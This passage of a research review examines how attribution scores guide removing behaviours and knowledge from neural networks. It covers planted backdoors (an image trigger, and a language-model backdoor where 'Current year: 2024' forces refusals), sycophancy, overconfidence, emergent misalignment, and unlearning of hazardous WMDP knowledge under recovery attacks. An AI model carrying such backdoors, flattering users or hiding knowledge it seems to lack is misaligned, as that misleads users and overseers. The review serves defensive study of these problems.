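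Two other studies support the distinction. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reset layers and retrained them on clean data to find where models memorize mislabeled examples. According to the paper, a loss of memorization doesn't prove that those layers stored it, because retraining can reach several solutions and only some preserve what the model memorized. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified parameter vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing methods for removing knowledge barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed the knowledge while the model was running. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

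So deletion is the stricter test of necessity, but it still has limits as a test of the scores:

- The deleted set may be necessary for almost everything, like the sets of heads and MLP blocks that Li and Subramani tested.
- Different sets can each be necessary, as when components work only together, so success doesn't show that the scores found the only location or the best one.
- A failed deletion doesn't prove that the scores were wrong about the intact model, because a backup may have taken over.
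- Choosing a set to delete is also a form of fitting. An editor who tries 50 sets and keeps the most effective one should compare it with the best of 50 random sets, and measure both on new prompts.

Zeroing the selected units' weights is a stricter test than retraining them, but it can be a worse edit. In the image-model study, zeroing scored 87.5 on erasure and retraining scored 97. An attack then brought the concept back in 88% of attempts after zeroing and 44% after retraining. Many editors delete components and then fine-tune the model to repair the damage. In that case, the control should delete a random set of components and apply the same fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning alone might suppress the behavior.

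An editor can test the ranking by deleting one group of components at a time, such as 1–20, then only 21–40, then only 41–60. If the scores are informative, the damage to the behavior should shrink with each group until it matches the random control. If the second group does as much damage as the first, the edit may still work, but the order of the scores had little to do with its success. Deleting backup components can appear harmless in this test, so it checks how well the scores describe the intact model, not whether they identify every component that could sustain the behavior.

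A more direct check requires knowing in advance which weights hold the information. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, inserted new information into a small set of weights and tested whether localization methods could find them. Boglioni and colleagues used planted information to check which weights an edit changes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the most effective existing method they tried scored 0.515, although it suppressed the information well. An edit given the right weights scored 0.915, and the deleted email addresses were harder to recover. But the planted weights were scattered at random through most of the network, so a method that selects whole heads or blocks would score close to chance on this test, even if it worked well on behaviors that training had concentrated in a few components.

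## Removing backdoors and unwanted behaviors by attribution

Planting a behavior also makes it easier to judge an edit, because the researchers know what should disappear. Shah and colleagues trained an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model give a particular answer. They then used COAR-EDIT, which turns their regression scores into edits, to choose the filters most responsible for the backdoor, and deleted them.

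### How COAR-EDIT chooses what to delete

COAR-EDIT needs target examples, on which the output should change, and reference examples, on which it should stay the same. The output f(z, C) is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, on example z, after ablating the components in C. The edit is effective at levels ε and δ if

average of |f(z, C) − f(z, ∅)| over reference examples ≤ ε

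average of |f(z, C) − f(z, ∅)| over target examples ≥ δ

The absolute values prevent a gain on one reference example from cancelling a loss on another. They also allow a change in either direction on the target examples, so the editor has to specify the direction when choosing components.

The regression gives every component a coefficient on every example, which estimates how much ablating the component would lower the output. COAR-EDIT then ranks components by a t-statistic:

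τ = (m − m′) / √(s²/n + s′²/n′)

Here m and s² are the mean and variance of the component's coefficients over the n target examples, and the primed symbols are the same quantities for the reference examples. The editor ablates the k components with the highest τ to lower the output on the target examples, or the k with the lowest τ to raise it.

The denominator favors consistent effects. Suppose there are 10 target and 50 reference examples, and all variances are 0.1 unless stated otherwise.

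| Component | Mean on target | Mean on reference | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 4.6 |
| B (variance of 1 on target) | 0.8 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 9.1 |

A ranks above B because its effect varies less between examples. But C ranks first even though ablating it would lower the output on the reference examples by 1. A high τ therefore doesn't guarantee that the side effect stays below ε, so the editor has to measure it after the removal. Shah and colleagues choose k using validation data.

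### A planted trigger and a forgotten class

The backdoored model was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Shah and colleagues added a blue square to the corner of half the airplane images, so the model learned to treat the square as a sign of an airplane. Its accuracy was 89% on ordinary test images but 37% when the square was added.

For each of ten training images, the researchers used the version with the square as a target example and the version without it as a reference example. Ablating 25 filters, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on images with the square to 84%, recovering 47 of the 52 points lost to the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by no more than one point. The correlation between the outputs with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92.

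Shah and colleagues report no random control for this edit. This matters less than usual, because random damage is unlikely to raise accuracy by 47 points. In a separate test on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ablating a random 1% of the filters slightly lowered accuracy. A more serious limitation is that the researchers already knew the trigger, whereas someone who only suspects a backdoor can't construct the paired images.

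The second edit, described earlier, cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% by ablating 8 of 22,720 filters. Shah and colleagues chose the filters using 10 fence images as targets and 50 random images as references. Accuracy on other classes stayed about the same, which is evidence against general damage to the classifier. The edit also worked on sketches and other altered versions of the images, and similar edits with 15 filters worked for folding chairs, military uniforms and revolvers.

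### Why these cases suit top-k removal

Both edits use zero ablation to compute the scores and to remove components, and COAR's coefficients give some credit to filters with backups. The sets are also small enough to limit the total effect of pairwise interactions, since 25 filters form only 300 pairs.

The backdoor is also easier to attribute because the paired images differ only in a simple artificial shape, a square. Visualizations of the ablated filters suggest that these filters respond to the square. Few harmful behaviors in language models have such a clear, visible cause.

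The ImageNet coefficients came from ablating about 1,100 filters at a time, which was less favorable because the edit removed only eight. Fitting the coefficients to smaller ablations might have led to a better choice of filters.

Two of their other edits show how much side effects can vary. In a model trained on photos of celebrities, ablating 26 filters raised accuracy on blond men, the group with the lowest accuracy, from 47% to 85%, but lowered overall test accuracy by 5%. Another model, CLIP, misclassified household objects when the image included a written word such as "taxi". Zeroing 300 of its 82,944 weight vectors raised accuracy from 51% to 89% on images with digitally added words and from 54% to 86% on photos with real written labels. The researchers had chosen the vectors using only digitally added words, so the improvement on real labels is good evidence that the edit generalizes.

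### What a remaining 20% means

The fence edit is only partial evidence for claim (c), that the behavior is gone. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model with no information about fences would label about 0.1% of them correctly. The edited model labels 20% correctly, so it still has a good deal of information about fences.

Accuracy may exaggerate how much of the model's ability to recognize the class was lost, because an image counts as wrong even if another class's logit is only slightly higher. The average logit difference, or the share of images with "chain-link fence" among the top five guesses, would better measure how much of that ability remains.

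The same remaining rate of 20% would be more serious for harmful answers, because a user can ask repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Anyone who gets this result from editing a model should report that the behavior fell from 66% to 20%, not that it was removed.

### A backdoor that survived in other words

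Language models can produce the same behavior in many ways, so a narrow measure of that behavior can make a failed edit look successful. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to contain three kinds of backdoor. In one, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model refuse any request with a fixed sentence.

The researchers scored each attention head by replacing its activation on an ordinary prompt with its average activation over prompts containing the trigger, then measuring how much likelier the backdoor's output became. They then set the highest-scoring heads to zero. They report in their summary that ablating about 3% of heads reduces the backdoor's success rate by over 90%.

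The fixed refusal was much harder to remove. A reproduction on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, compares the original figures with results on new prompts. In the original tests, with 32 heads ablated, the exact sentence still appeared in 70% of Llama-2's responses and 91% of Qwen2.5's. On the new prompts, the rates were 65% and 74%.

Even these figures overstated the success in Llama-2. Of its 256 responses, 58 refused in different words, such as "We are sorry", and the exact-match measure counted these as successes. When a language model classified the responses by meaning, about 99% were refusals, so the apparent 30% success rate was closer to 1%. The classifier was about 95% accurate on 280 hand-checked responses.

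The edit also damaged ordinary behavior. Removing two heads from Qwen2.5 worsened its answers to requests without the trigger, while the backdoor began to weaken only after four were removed. Both models started to refuse some harmless requests. One possible reason is that a backdoor can use components that also serve other functions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* finds that the heads involved in backdoors that make a model switch languages overlap with those that normally encode the output language. The Jaccard index was 0.18 to 0.43, which means that sets of equal size would share about 31% to 60% of their heads.

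The scoring method may also have contributed to the failure, because inserting triggered activations into an ordinary run is closer to testing whether a component is sufficient to cause the behavior than whether it is necessary.

A poor measure can also lead researchers to edit the wrong layer. The reproduction tested a related method that subtracts a "backdoor vector" from the activations of one layer. Layer 20 of Llama-2 looked best when the measure was a count of the exact sentence, but 69.5% of the responses after subtracting the vector there were a different stock refusal. Subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

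### Sycophancy: useful heads, but no random control

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong answer. They scored each attention head by replacing its output at the last token with its output on the same question without the user's answer. The score was the share of the lost logit difference that this replacement restored.

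A second experiment swapped the letters of two answers without any user opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads from layer 17 onward had large effects in both experiments, so they probably retrieve answers in general. Some earlier heads had large effects only when the user stated an opinion. Like a cross-task control run before removal, this comparison keeps heads that the model needs for every question off the list of heads to remove.

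| Model | Sycophantic answers after patching, from 100% | Largest gain in accuracy under a wrong opinion from zeroing one head | Largest loss in ordinary accuracy from zeroing one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

Patching can't serve as a permanent edit, and zeroing a head also removes functions unrelated to the opinion. To choose which heads to delete, Chen and colleagues therefore used the patching scores only to make a shortlist. They then reranked those heads by exact ablation, setting each one to zero and measuring the accuracy that remained with and without an opinion. Zeroing a few of these heads together removed most of the sycophancy in Llama with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

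The researchers did not ablate random heads for comparison. This would have been especially useful because they kept only questions on which the opinion changed the model's answer, so the sycophancy rate started at 100% and could only fall. Almost any disturbance might therefore change some borderline answers back. They also do not mention using separate questions to choose the heads and to test the effect of deleting them.

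Eight of the top ten heads stayed in the top ten when the questions had no answer letters, when the user objected in a second message, or when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. Only four stayed when the user just asked "Are you sure?", and other heads then appeared to suppress the model's original answer. An edit that stops the model from agreeing with stated opinions may therefore leave it just as likely to give in to vague doubt.

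Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, obtained a clearer failure. They prompted Gemma-2 to agree out of warmth, to flatter, or to avoid conflict, and found eight directions in the activations that summarized each style. Adding these directions on neutral prompts reproduced 98% of the change in behavior for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. They measured the effect of removing the directions by

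necessity = (K − K_random) / (K_full − K_random)

where K is the change in next-token predictions after the removal, K_random the change after removing random directions, and K_full the change after zeroing the whole layer. The result was below 7% for every style. The directions came from a statistical summary of activations, not from attribution scores, but the result is a warning about any score that rewards sufficiency.

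### Overconfidence: the same ten components, different results

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured the behavior as the average logit of six high ratings minus the average logit of six low ones. They used EAP-IG to score attention heads and MLP blocks, comparing each prompt containing a wrong answer with the same prompt containing the right answer. They then replaced the top ten components' outputs at the last token with those components' average outputs on the prompts containing right answers.

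They judged the result by the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) · |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The table also includes steering, which subtracts part of the difference between the two kinds of prompt from each component's output instead of replacing that output.

| Model and questions | ECE before | After replacing ten components | Best steering |
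|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQOpen | 0.626 | 0.615 | 0.109 |

The first row shows a 97% reduction and the third only 3%, although the lists of top components for the different question sets largely overlapped. Steering was more reliable, but its figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried several steering strengths and reported the best result on the same data.

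A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 20% of the time and always reports 20% confidence has an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, also rewards that separation. For Llama on PopQA, replacement gave the lowest ECE, but moderate steering gave a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161).

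The scores imperfectly predicted the effects of removing components. For Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, the effects of ablating the ten components individually summed to about 20.3, but ablating them together had an effect of 8.5, so the components partly depend on one another. In Llama, several early MLP blocks in the top ten had no effect when ablated alone. Zhao and colleagues think these blocks only relay information. Another possible explanation is that the blocks matter at earlier tokens, since the ablation changed only the last one.

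The counterfactual also failed to isolate truth, because the chosen components seem to raise the model's confidence in its own answer whether or not that answer is correct. When the researchers replaced the right answer with another plausible wrong one, the behavior measure fell almost as much (by 7.7 instead of 8.5) and the top ten components were the same.

Zhao and colleagues report neither a random control nor a test of other abilities. Someone who only needs better confidence ratings can also get them without editing the network. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into probability, reached an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA and 0.026 on MMLU, though it requires labeled answers to fit the curve.

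### Tracing misaligned completions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attribution at OpenAI to study a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They scored the features of a sparse autoencoder, which they call latents. If a is the activation vector at one token, ā its average over many prompts, d a latent's direction, and g the gradient of the loss on a particular completion, the score is

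δ = −(g·d) · ((a − ā)·d)

This is attribution patching with a mean baseline, which estimates how much the loss would rise if the latent took its average value. The researchers averaged the score over the prompt and subtracted the score for an acceptable completion of the same prompt. Using 35 such pairs, they selected the top 100 latents, typically out of two million. They repeated the analysis with 148 pairs for a model that inappropriately validated users' beliefs.

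They then steered the model with one latent at a time and had GPT-5 grade the answers. They compared the 100 latents with the highest attribution scores to the 100 whose activity differed most from that in an aligned model. In both cases, more of the high-attribution latents reduced the bad behavior, and many had effects outside the typical range for random latents. But the researchers did not delete the latents, and steering can push an activation far beyond its baseline. The results show that attribution finds useful places to intervene, but not that the behavior depends on those latents.

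The top-ranked latent may also not be specific to either behavior, because the same one, associated with provocative language, ranked first for both. Deleting latents may also address only part of the problem. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found latents that had become less active in misaligned models and could realign them when reactivated. Deleting the overactive latents would not directly restore the activity of these.

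Other methods choose components by association alone. *SGM* (2025) reduces toxicity in models that handle images and text. It gives each neuron a score, *a*, for how well its activation separates toxic examples from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a neuron scores above a threshold, the method multiplies its activation by 2(1 − *a*), so a neuron with a score of 0.9 keeps 20% of its activation. Damping is gentler than deletion, but a neuron may respond to toxic text without helping to produce it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's comparison is a reason to check such neurons by ablation before damping them.

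### Comparing the evidence

| Case | Unit | Score | Baseline or change | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image backdoor | 25 filters | COAR t-statistic | Zero | Images without the trigger | Accuracy with trigger rose from 37% to 84% |
| Forgotten class | 8 filters | COAR t-statistic | Zero | Other classes | Accuracy fell from 66% to 20% |
| Refusal backdoor, Llama-2 | 32 heads | Patching from triggered prompts | Zero | Requests without the trigger | About 99% refusals remained |
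| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1 | 4 heads | Patching | Value without the opinion | Swapped answer letters, during scoring | Rate fell from 100% to 13.5% |
| Sycophancy styles | 8 directions | Summary of activations | Removal of the directions | Random directions | Less than 7% of the full disruption |
| Overconfidence, Llama-3.2 | 10 heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | Mean | None for the removal | ECE fell by 97% on one dataset, 3% on another |
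| Misaligned completions | Single latents | Attribution patching | Steering | Random latents | Many latents reduced the behavior; no deletion |
| Harmful answers | Single weights | Gradient estimate | Zero | Matched random weights | Sharp fall; random removal had almost no effect |

The last row is the experiment by Orgad and colleagues, which had the most careful random control of these cases. They also deleted three random sets of weights, matched to the chosen ones by number in each part of the network and by magnitude, since deleting larger weights can do more damage. This left both harmful answers and general abilities almost unchanged, so the fall in harmful answers depended on which weights they removed, not just on how many or how large.

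Similar controls would have been feasible in the other studies. For the refusal backdoor, testing ten random sets of 32 heads on 256 prompts with the trigger and 256 without it would take 5,120 responses, and the reproduction had already classified 3,584. Testing whether the behavior returns after fine-tuning takes more work, but it can change the conclusion. In Orgad and colleagues' edited models, fine-tuning restored most of the harmful behavior. The other language-model studies did not retrain their models after intervening, so they do not show how long the improvements would last.

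## Removing hazardous or private knowledge by attribution

Unlearning means making a trained model lose particular knowledge, such as how to culture a pathogen or someone's phone number, while it keeps the rest. Training a new model without the relevant text would be the most reliable way, but it costs too much, so developers try to change the finished model. They can use attribution to choose which components to delete, as COAR-EDIT did to make an image classifier forget chain-link fences, or to choose which weights to retrain while the others stay frozen.

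If an editor deletes a set R, the result is D(R), and the earlier conditions for top-k removal apply. If the editor retrains R, the result also depends on how training changes those weights, which no score of the intact model measures. Most research on removing knowledge from language models involves retraining.

### Looking up a fact and reading it out

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) compared several ways of choosing which weights to retrain in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One task was to make the models name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes while still naming the correct sport for the others.

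The researchers distinguish two stages of recall. Certain MLP layers first look up the fact, adding the athlete's sport to the residual stream. Other components then read it out and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the final answer, so they tend to favor components in the readout stage.

Suppose ten components each store one athlete's sport, and one head reads out all ten sports. The behavior measure is the share of athletes whose sport the model names. Ablating the head lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating one store lowers it by only 0.1, so the head ranks first. But if another head reads out the same facts for multiple-choice questions, the model can still answer those without the first head. Ablating all ten stores would end the behavior in both formats. Someone editing the model could spot the problem by scoring the components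 on athletes the model should remember, because the head reads out their sports too.

To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they patched the paths from MLP blocks to the readout components and chose the blocks with the largest effect. They then retrained the chosen weights so that the model gave the false answers, with penalties for forgetting other facts or getting worse at ordinary text. The sets of weights chosen by lookup, by causal tracing and at random had the same number of parameters.

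The researchers trained the edits on one sentence format and also tested them on multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the models chose the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often after edits to the lookup layers than after any other edit. To see whether the lost knowledge could be recovered, the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the lost knowledge came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After edits guided by causal tracing, the researchers could still use probes to read the true sport from early layers almost perfectly, which helps to explain the difference.

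This is good evidence that the choice of weights matters, but not that high attribution scores identify the right ones. Retraining only the weights chosen by their effect on the output often did no better than retraining the whole model, which agrees with the earlier finding by Hase and colleagues. The successful method scored components by their contribution to an intermediate step.

### Localized and random sets on hazardous knowledge

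Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, studied knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They used WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Their method, LOCUS, pairs each hazardous prompt h with a harmless prompt b on the same topic. If s is the logit of the right answer minus the average logit of the others, a module's score is

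[s(h) − s(h with the module's activation from b)] + [s(b with the module's activation from h) − s(b)]

The first bracket tests necessity by noising, and the second tests sufficiency by denoising. LOCUS applies this score to whole layers, then to attention and MLP blocks, then to single weight matrices, keeping the top 20% each time. Within the remaining matrices, it ranks individual weights by the size of the weight multiplied by its gradient and typically selects the top 1%.

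LOCUS edits the model in two steps. It first removes the input directions that distinguish hazardous prompts from harmless ones, except those that ordinary text also uses. It then trains the selected weights to forget, removing from each update the directions that would most affect other abilities.

The table shows accuracy in Qwen3-8B after separate edits for each subject.

| Knowledge removed | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
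|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| Biology | 37.8% | 61.2% | 59.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 64.1% | 39.9% | 59.1% |
| Chemistry | 64.3% | 61.0% | 38.9% |

By the earlier definition, the specificity gaps are 20 to 26 points, far larger than Li and Subramani found for whole heads and MLP blocks. The edits clearly don't damage multiple-choice answering in general, but they don't remove all the hazardous knowledge. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so with an average accuracy of 38.9%, the model keeps more than a third of its original lead over guessing.

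Das and Roy also applied the same intervention to random sets of the same size. The localized sets generally lowered accuracy much more when the sets were small or medium-sized, but the difference shrank for larger sets. Some narrowing is inevitable, even if localization is perfect. If 20 of 100 modules matter, a localized set of 10 contains 10 relevant modules, while a random set of 10 contains two on average. For sets of 80, the numbers are 20 and 16. Comparing large sets can therefore hide a real difference in the quality of the scores.

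LOCUS also preserved other abilities better than gradient ascent, an untargeted edit that trains the whole model to get the hazardous questions wrong. Gradient ascent reached a similar average WMDP accuracy of 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of other abilities, compared with 95.8% for LOCUS. The exact difference is uncertain, because the individual benchmark results in the paper imply about 79% for gradient ascent. LOCUS also edits the model differently, so we can't attribute the whole advantage to localization. But when Das and Roy removed one stage of LOCUS at a time, removing localization did the most harm to the balance between forgetting and keeping other abilities in all three models they tested.

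Retraining on the subject still restored hazardous knowledge in every method's models, which started from about 40% accuracy. The LOCUS models generally regained it more slowly.

### Four localization methods that failed to beat untargeted edits

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) set a stricter standard. An edit must withstand retraining as well as spare related knowledge, because anyone can retrain a model once its developer publishes the weights. They tested four methods on harmless facts.

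| Method | What it removes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VPD | Pieces of the weights of a 67-million-parameter model | Weak edits left the facts intact; stronger ones harmed neighboring facts or general text |
| tPD | Pieces of the MLP weights in ten layers of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy on film directors fell from 0.90 to 0.66–0.70 before neighboring facts suffered |
| PISCES | Internal features of a concept in Gemma-2-2B | The knowledge resisted recovery, but also did so after several edits to random features |
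| Embedding resets | The input vectors of 140 tokens for particular names | Recall fell to 0.06, but vectors from another model restored it to 0.77–0.82 |

VPD and tPD split weight matrices into simpler pieces that an editor can delete separately. VPD failed at every setting, even on the 34 facts that Proud and Fram used to fit the pieces, so poor generalization does not explain the failure.

With tPD, deleting the localized pieces was more specific than deleting random ones, clearly in one run and slightly in another. The scores therefore gave some information about where the facts were stored, but not enough to delete them cleanly. This may be because tPD covered only ten layers, so deletion couldn't remove anything stored elsewhere.

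Proud and Fram compared tPD with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains a model to replace its activations on the unwanted subject with a meaningless pattern. RMU lowered accuracy on the film facts by about 0.70, roughly three times as much as tPD. But they didn't check whether RMU stayed within the same limit on damage at that depth. The experiment therefore shows that tPD achieved little under that limit, but leaves open whether RMU would have achieved more.

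In the last row, it is unclear how much knowledge the original vectors held, because the replacement vectors also contained facts. They raised recall from 0.03 to 0.60 even in a reference model trained without text about these names. The method also needs tokens dedicated to single names, and only 1 of the 307 tokens checked in Qwen3 qualified.

Proud and Fram also found ways a test can mislead an editor. Two models that refused all 159 of their geography questions still picked the right answer 91% of the time when the researchers asked about each candidate in a list that included it. The researchers also retrained one model with a very gentle attack to recover its ability to write Perl. When they rounded the retrained model to the 16-bit format in which developers usually release models, 82% of the recovered ability disappeared. An editor who tested only the rounded model would have underestimated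 what the attack had recovered.

A failed recovery attack is also meaningless if the attack never works. Proud and Fram did not attack the tPD edits because their attacks had recovered less than half of what RMU removed.

### Do the located weights have to be the ones that change?

Lee and colleagues tested the assumption behind localized unlearning, which is that success depends on updating the particular weights thought to be relevant. They reexamined existing methods that train only those weights, then ran controlled experiments, and concluded that no particular set has to change for unlearning to succeed. But this is evidence about retraining, and many sets of weights may be able to learn to suppress a fact even if the intact model depends on only one of them to produce it.

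Such experiments have no known right answer to check against, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Boglioni and colleagues point out that using one attribution method's top weights as the right answer is circular, because it measures only how well other methods agree with that one. Li and Subramani found low agreement even between two respectable methods, EAP-IG and RelP, so either would score badly if the other supplied the right answers.

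*LACUNA* avoids this by fixing the location before the model learns the facts:

1. Boglioni and colleagues took 1,200 invented people with email addresses, phone numbers and other details, and divided them into six groups.
2. They assigned each group a different random 5% of the weights, excluding the last two layers and a few other parts.
3. They continued training language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them.
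4. They asked unlearning methods to remove three groups' details and keep the other three groups' details.
5. They compared the weights that each method changed with the 15% that held the unwanted details.

The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the 15% changed more than a randomly chosen weight from the rest. The researchers also tried other measures of change, such as whether the weight moved back toward its value before the facts were inserted, and used each method's best result.

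Of the three methods tested, AlphaEdit changes MLP layers that earlier causal tracing had linked to facts, and MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the network where the unwanted and wanted knowledge diverge. SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely, without localizing the knowledge first. It scored 0.515, the highest of the three, so the two localizing methods did no better at finding the planted weights. Those weights were scattered, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because scoring the methods only within the parts they edited did not improve their scores.

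SimNPO nevertheless suppressed email addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, the edit given the right weights. This supports Lee and colleagues, since the output alone gave little sign of whether the right weights had changed. In the recovery test described earlier, which used up to 200 prompts for each deleted address, OracleGrad leaked the fewest addresses, SimNPO leaked some, and the other two leaked many. But for phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did.

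OracleGrad and SimNPO also train toward different objectives. The main comparison doesn't include an edit that applies OracleGrad's objective to an equally large random set of weights, so it can't show how much of the advantage comes from location. *LACUNA* measures where a model stores facts, not what it needs to retrieve them, so a method that disabled the readout stage could stop every answer and still score near chance.

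Zeroing the planted weights would remove the facts, but also the useful values those weights held before the facts were added. Restoring the old values would be a fairer test, but a developer can do that only with a copy of the model from before it learned the facts. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store facts in such well-defined places, and suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights during training.

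### Components whose roles move during retraining

Even a correct map of the intact model may go out of date once training starts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, repeatedly traced the circuits for several tasks while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Their components were weight matrices. They measured change by

circuit distance = Σ |effect of connection e after training − its effect before|, with the sum over all connections e

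Attention circuits changed more than MLP circuits, and circuits for skills changed more than circuits for facts. In units of 10⁻⁵, the distances for two skills, continuing repeated sequences and reversing lists, were 1.5 to 1.6 for attention matrices and 0.7 to 0.8 for MLP matrices. For two sets of facts, they were 1.1 to 1.2 for attention and 0.4 to 0.5 for MLP, in the same units. Circuits changed even for examples that the model already answered perfectly.

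Circuit distance doesn't distinguish between a role moving to another connection and a role weakening. If two connections have effects of 0.6 and 0.3, swapping the effects gives a distance of 0.6, and so does reducing them to 0.3 and 0. The results show that training changes the circuit, but some of this change may be weakening rather than movement.

The researchers also compared three ways of making the model unlearn how to continue repeated sequences: retraining every matrix, only those in the circuit, or an equal number chosen at random. In the table, forgetting is one minus accuracy on that task, and retention is accuracy on a separate set of science questions.

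| Matrices retrained | Biology (WMDP): forgetting | Biology: retention | Skill: forgetting | Skill: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Localized | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Localized sets beat random ones by 0.020 in forgetting biology but only 0.003 in forgetting the skill. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by the stability of MLP circuits, which hold most factual knowledge. If the relevant matrices stay the same during training, the original localization remains useful. They argue that localization looks effective in the literature because most studies test it on facts.

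The explanation is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly. Forgetting of 0.736 means 26.4% accuracy on biology, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and accuracy with the random set was 28.4%. Accuracy on the skill was already below 5% with either set. Neither comparison had much room for a difference to appear, so stopping the training earlier would have been a better test.

A separate experiment supports the idea more directly. The researchers fine-tuned a whole model on arithmetic and traced its circuit, then restarted from the original model and trained only the matrices in that circuit. This worked better than training the matrices in the original model's circuit, which had no substantial advantage over training random ones. The procedure needs a full training run before the localized one, so it is more useful for testing the theory than for saving work.

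If the editor fine-tunes the model after a deletion to repair other abilities, or someone retrains it to recover the knowledge, components that had low scores in the original model may start producing the behavior. This doesn't affect the immediate result of the deletion, but the editor should measure the behavior and score the components again after any repair.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of control. Localized sets usually did at least slightly better than random sets of the same size, including the sets tPD selected in Proud and Fram's otherwise negative study. Beating a good untargeted edit is harder, because that edit can use every weight in the model. Attribution scores can therefore pick out better sets than chance would and still not improve on ordinary unlearning.

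The result also depends on how the model is edited. Proud and Fram deleted the pieces that tPD found, whereas Guo and colleagues retrained their chosen weights with penalties that protected other facts. Retraining can avoid or repair damage that deletion would cause, but it can also train the wrong weights to suppress an answer. The PISCES control suggests that some edits resist recovery partly because of how they change the model, regardless of which features they target.

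The evidence on how the choice of unit matters is weaker. Guo and colleagues retrained whole MLP matrices, Das and Roy selected individual weights, and tPD used pieces of matrices. The studies also differed in their models, facts and edits, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the unit.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, however, the task mattered. The choice of weights made a large difference when they changed the sports of a few athletes, but most choices worked about equally well when they changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf. An edit to a whole category may succeed by changing the shared readout, while an edit to scattered individuals has to distinguish them from everyone else.

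A single experiment could test these explanations. Researchers could choose sets of components by effect on the output, by contribution to the lookup stage and at random, then test deletion and retraining separately on each set at several sizes. They would need to stop every edit at the same limit on damage to neighboring facts, test the knowledge in more than one format, and use a recovery attack that works against an untargeted edit. If the localized sets outperformed the random ones only after retraining, they would be good places to train but not necessarily parts that the original model needed. If they also did so after deletion, the scores would have identified components that the knowledge depends on.
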